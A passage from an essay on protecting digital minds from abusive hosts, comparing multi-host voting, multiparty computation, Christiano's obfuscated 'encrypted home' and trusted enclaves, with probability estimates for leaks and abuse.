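Engineers often deal with unreliable parts by using several of them. Suppose the original sends a copy to each of three hosts, and each host has an independent 5% chance of failing. The original gives all three copies the same inputs and accepts whichever result at least two of them return. This requires exact arithmetic, since otherwise honest copies could disagree. The vote can go wrong only if at least two hosts fail:

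3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

This is much better than 5%, and it may overstate the danger, because two corrupted copies win the vote only if they return the same false result. But a single failure is enough to leak the mind:

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

With five hosts, a majority fails in about 0.1% of cases, while at least one host leaks the mind in about 23%. Adding hosts therefore protects the mind's integrity but makes a leak more likely.

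*Defensive technologies for a world with digital minds* suggests multiparty computation, in which several machines compute together without any of them seeing the data. If any two of the three hosts could reconstruct the mind, a leak would require two of them to fail, so the chance of a leak would also be 0.7%. If reconstruction required all three, the chance would fall to 1 in 8,000, but any one host could then stop the mind by dropping out. If each host has a 5% chance of dropping out, the mind has a 14% chance of being stopped. Running a whole mind this way would also be very slow.

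These figures depend on the hosts failing independently, which seems doubtful. Chuang and colleagues used one method against both Intel's and AMD's processors, and the Intel key they extracted also got them past Nvidia's attestation. De Meulemeester and colleagues trace DDRop to missing freshness in both Intel's and AMD's server designs. Three hosts in one country must also obey the same courts.

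Suppose each host still has a 5% chance of failing, but this now includes a 2% chance that all three fail together from a shared cause. The chance that a majority fails rises from 0.7% to about 2.3%, which removes much of the benefit of voting. The chance of a leak falls slightly, from 14% to 11%, because more of the failures coincide.

Hosts whose chips share a flaw don't always fail together, because someone still has to exploit it. For attacks that need an interposer, the original may gain more from hosts who have no connection with each other than from hosts with different processors.

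### Christiano's encrypted home

The proposal in *Secure homes for digital people* would remove the need to trust a chip maker at all. It relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs. If two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody can tell which of them a scrambled version came from. Christiano would put the mind and its virtual home inside a scrambled program that also contains a secret key. The program runs in steps:

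1. The host gives the program the mind's encrypted state and a new input.
2. The program checks its own signature on the state, decrypts the state and computes the mind's next state.
3. It encrypts and signs the new state and returns it to the host with any message from the mind.

The host can run these steps on any computer but never sees the mind unencrypted. A host who changes the program or the state cannot make the mind continue, so there is no attestation quote to forge. The host can still rerun old states, so Christiano adds the single-timeline schemes.

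The difficulty is that obfuscation slows computation by a factor Christiano puts at something like 10¹⁰. At that rate, a computer that could otherwise run the mind at normal speed would need about 317 years to run one second of its life.

He hopes to obfuscate only a small controller and run the rest by methods that need less computation. Fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, might eventually multiply the computation needed by 100 to 1,000. Alternatively, the controller could send most of the work to an untrusted computer and check a proof of the result, which he thinks might come closer to a factor of 2 than 100. This would ensure that the result is correct but wouldn't keep it private, so the work would have to be encrypted first. He hopes this encryption could also add little computation, since the mind only needs to hide what state the brain is in,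 not that the computer is simulating a brain.

He would not be surprised if the total slowdown came down to a factor of 2, but he also finds 10 or 10,000 plausible. A day of the mind's life would take two days at a factor of 2 and 27 years at 10,000. Enclaves slow most work by well under half, so the encrypted home can come close to their speed only near the bottom of this range.

The home would have weaknesses of its own. Somebody might break the cryptography, or try trillions of inputs until one exploited a bug in the home's software. The host might also persuade the mind to reveal its own code, and an enclave doesn't prevent persuasion either. Christiano suggests building the home so that the mind can't read its own code, but he thinks enough persuasion could probably still cause trouble.

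Christiano expects the slowdown to be impractical for most digital minds. He thinks trust and physical control are more likely than cryptography to solve the problem. Custody endorsements are a modest step in that direction.

### Making abuse expensive

Defenders of enclaves can accept most of the pessimist's premises and still reject the conclusion by arguing that an enclave only has to make abuse costly and likely to be discovered. Dionna Glaze, the former Google engineer, points out that no security layer has ever been bulletproof. *Defensive technologies for a world with digital minds* concedes that nobody can make a physical object perfectly secure, but argues that its owner can make breaking into it prohibitively expensive.

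The pessimist also overlooks that a break harms a mind only if its host uses it. Suppose one host in ten would abuse a mind given the chance, and the enclave stops these hosts until the first serious break, which again has a 5% chance each year. A mind that picks its host at random then has these chances of avoiding abuse:

| Length of stay | Without an enclave | With an enclave |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 90% | 99.5% |
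| 10 years | 90% | 96% |
| 50 years | 90% | 91% |

The enclave removes 95% of the risk over a one-year stay but very little over 50 years, when the mind's safety depends almost entirely on whether it chose an honest host. This fits Christiano's expectation about trust.

The table assumes that every dishonest host uses an attack as soon as one exists. Some would not bother with an attack that took skill, special equipment and weeks of work, so accounting for deterrence should improve the figures. Since the equipment is now cheap, how many are deterred would depend mostly on their skill and on what the mind is worth to them.

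The weaker of the defenders' two arguments is that an attack would be detected. A forged attestation quote looks just like a real one, so the enclave does not reveal a successful attack. Detection depends on an employee noticing a colleague opening a server, or refusing an order to carry out an attack and telling the press. Glaze thinks fear of such a whistleblower would stop a cloud company from ordering a theft, but that fear would not deter a stranger with a server at home, who has no staff who might report it.
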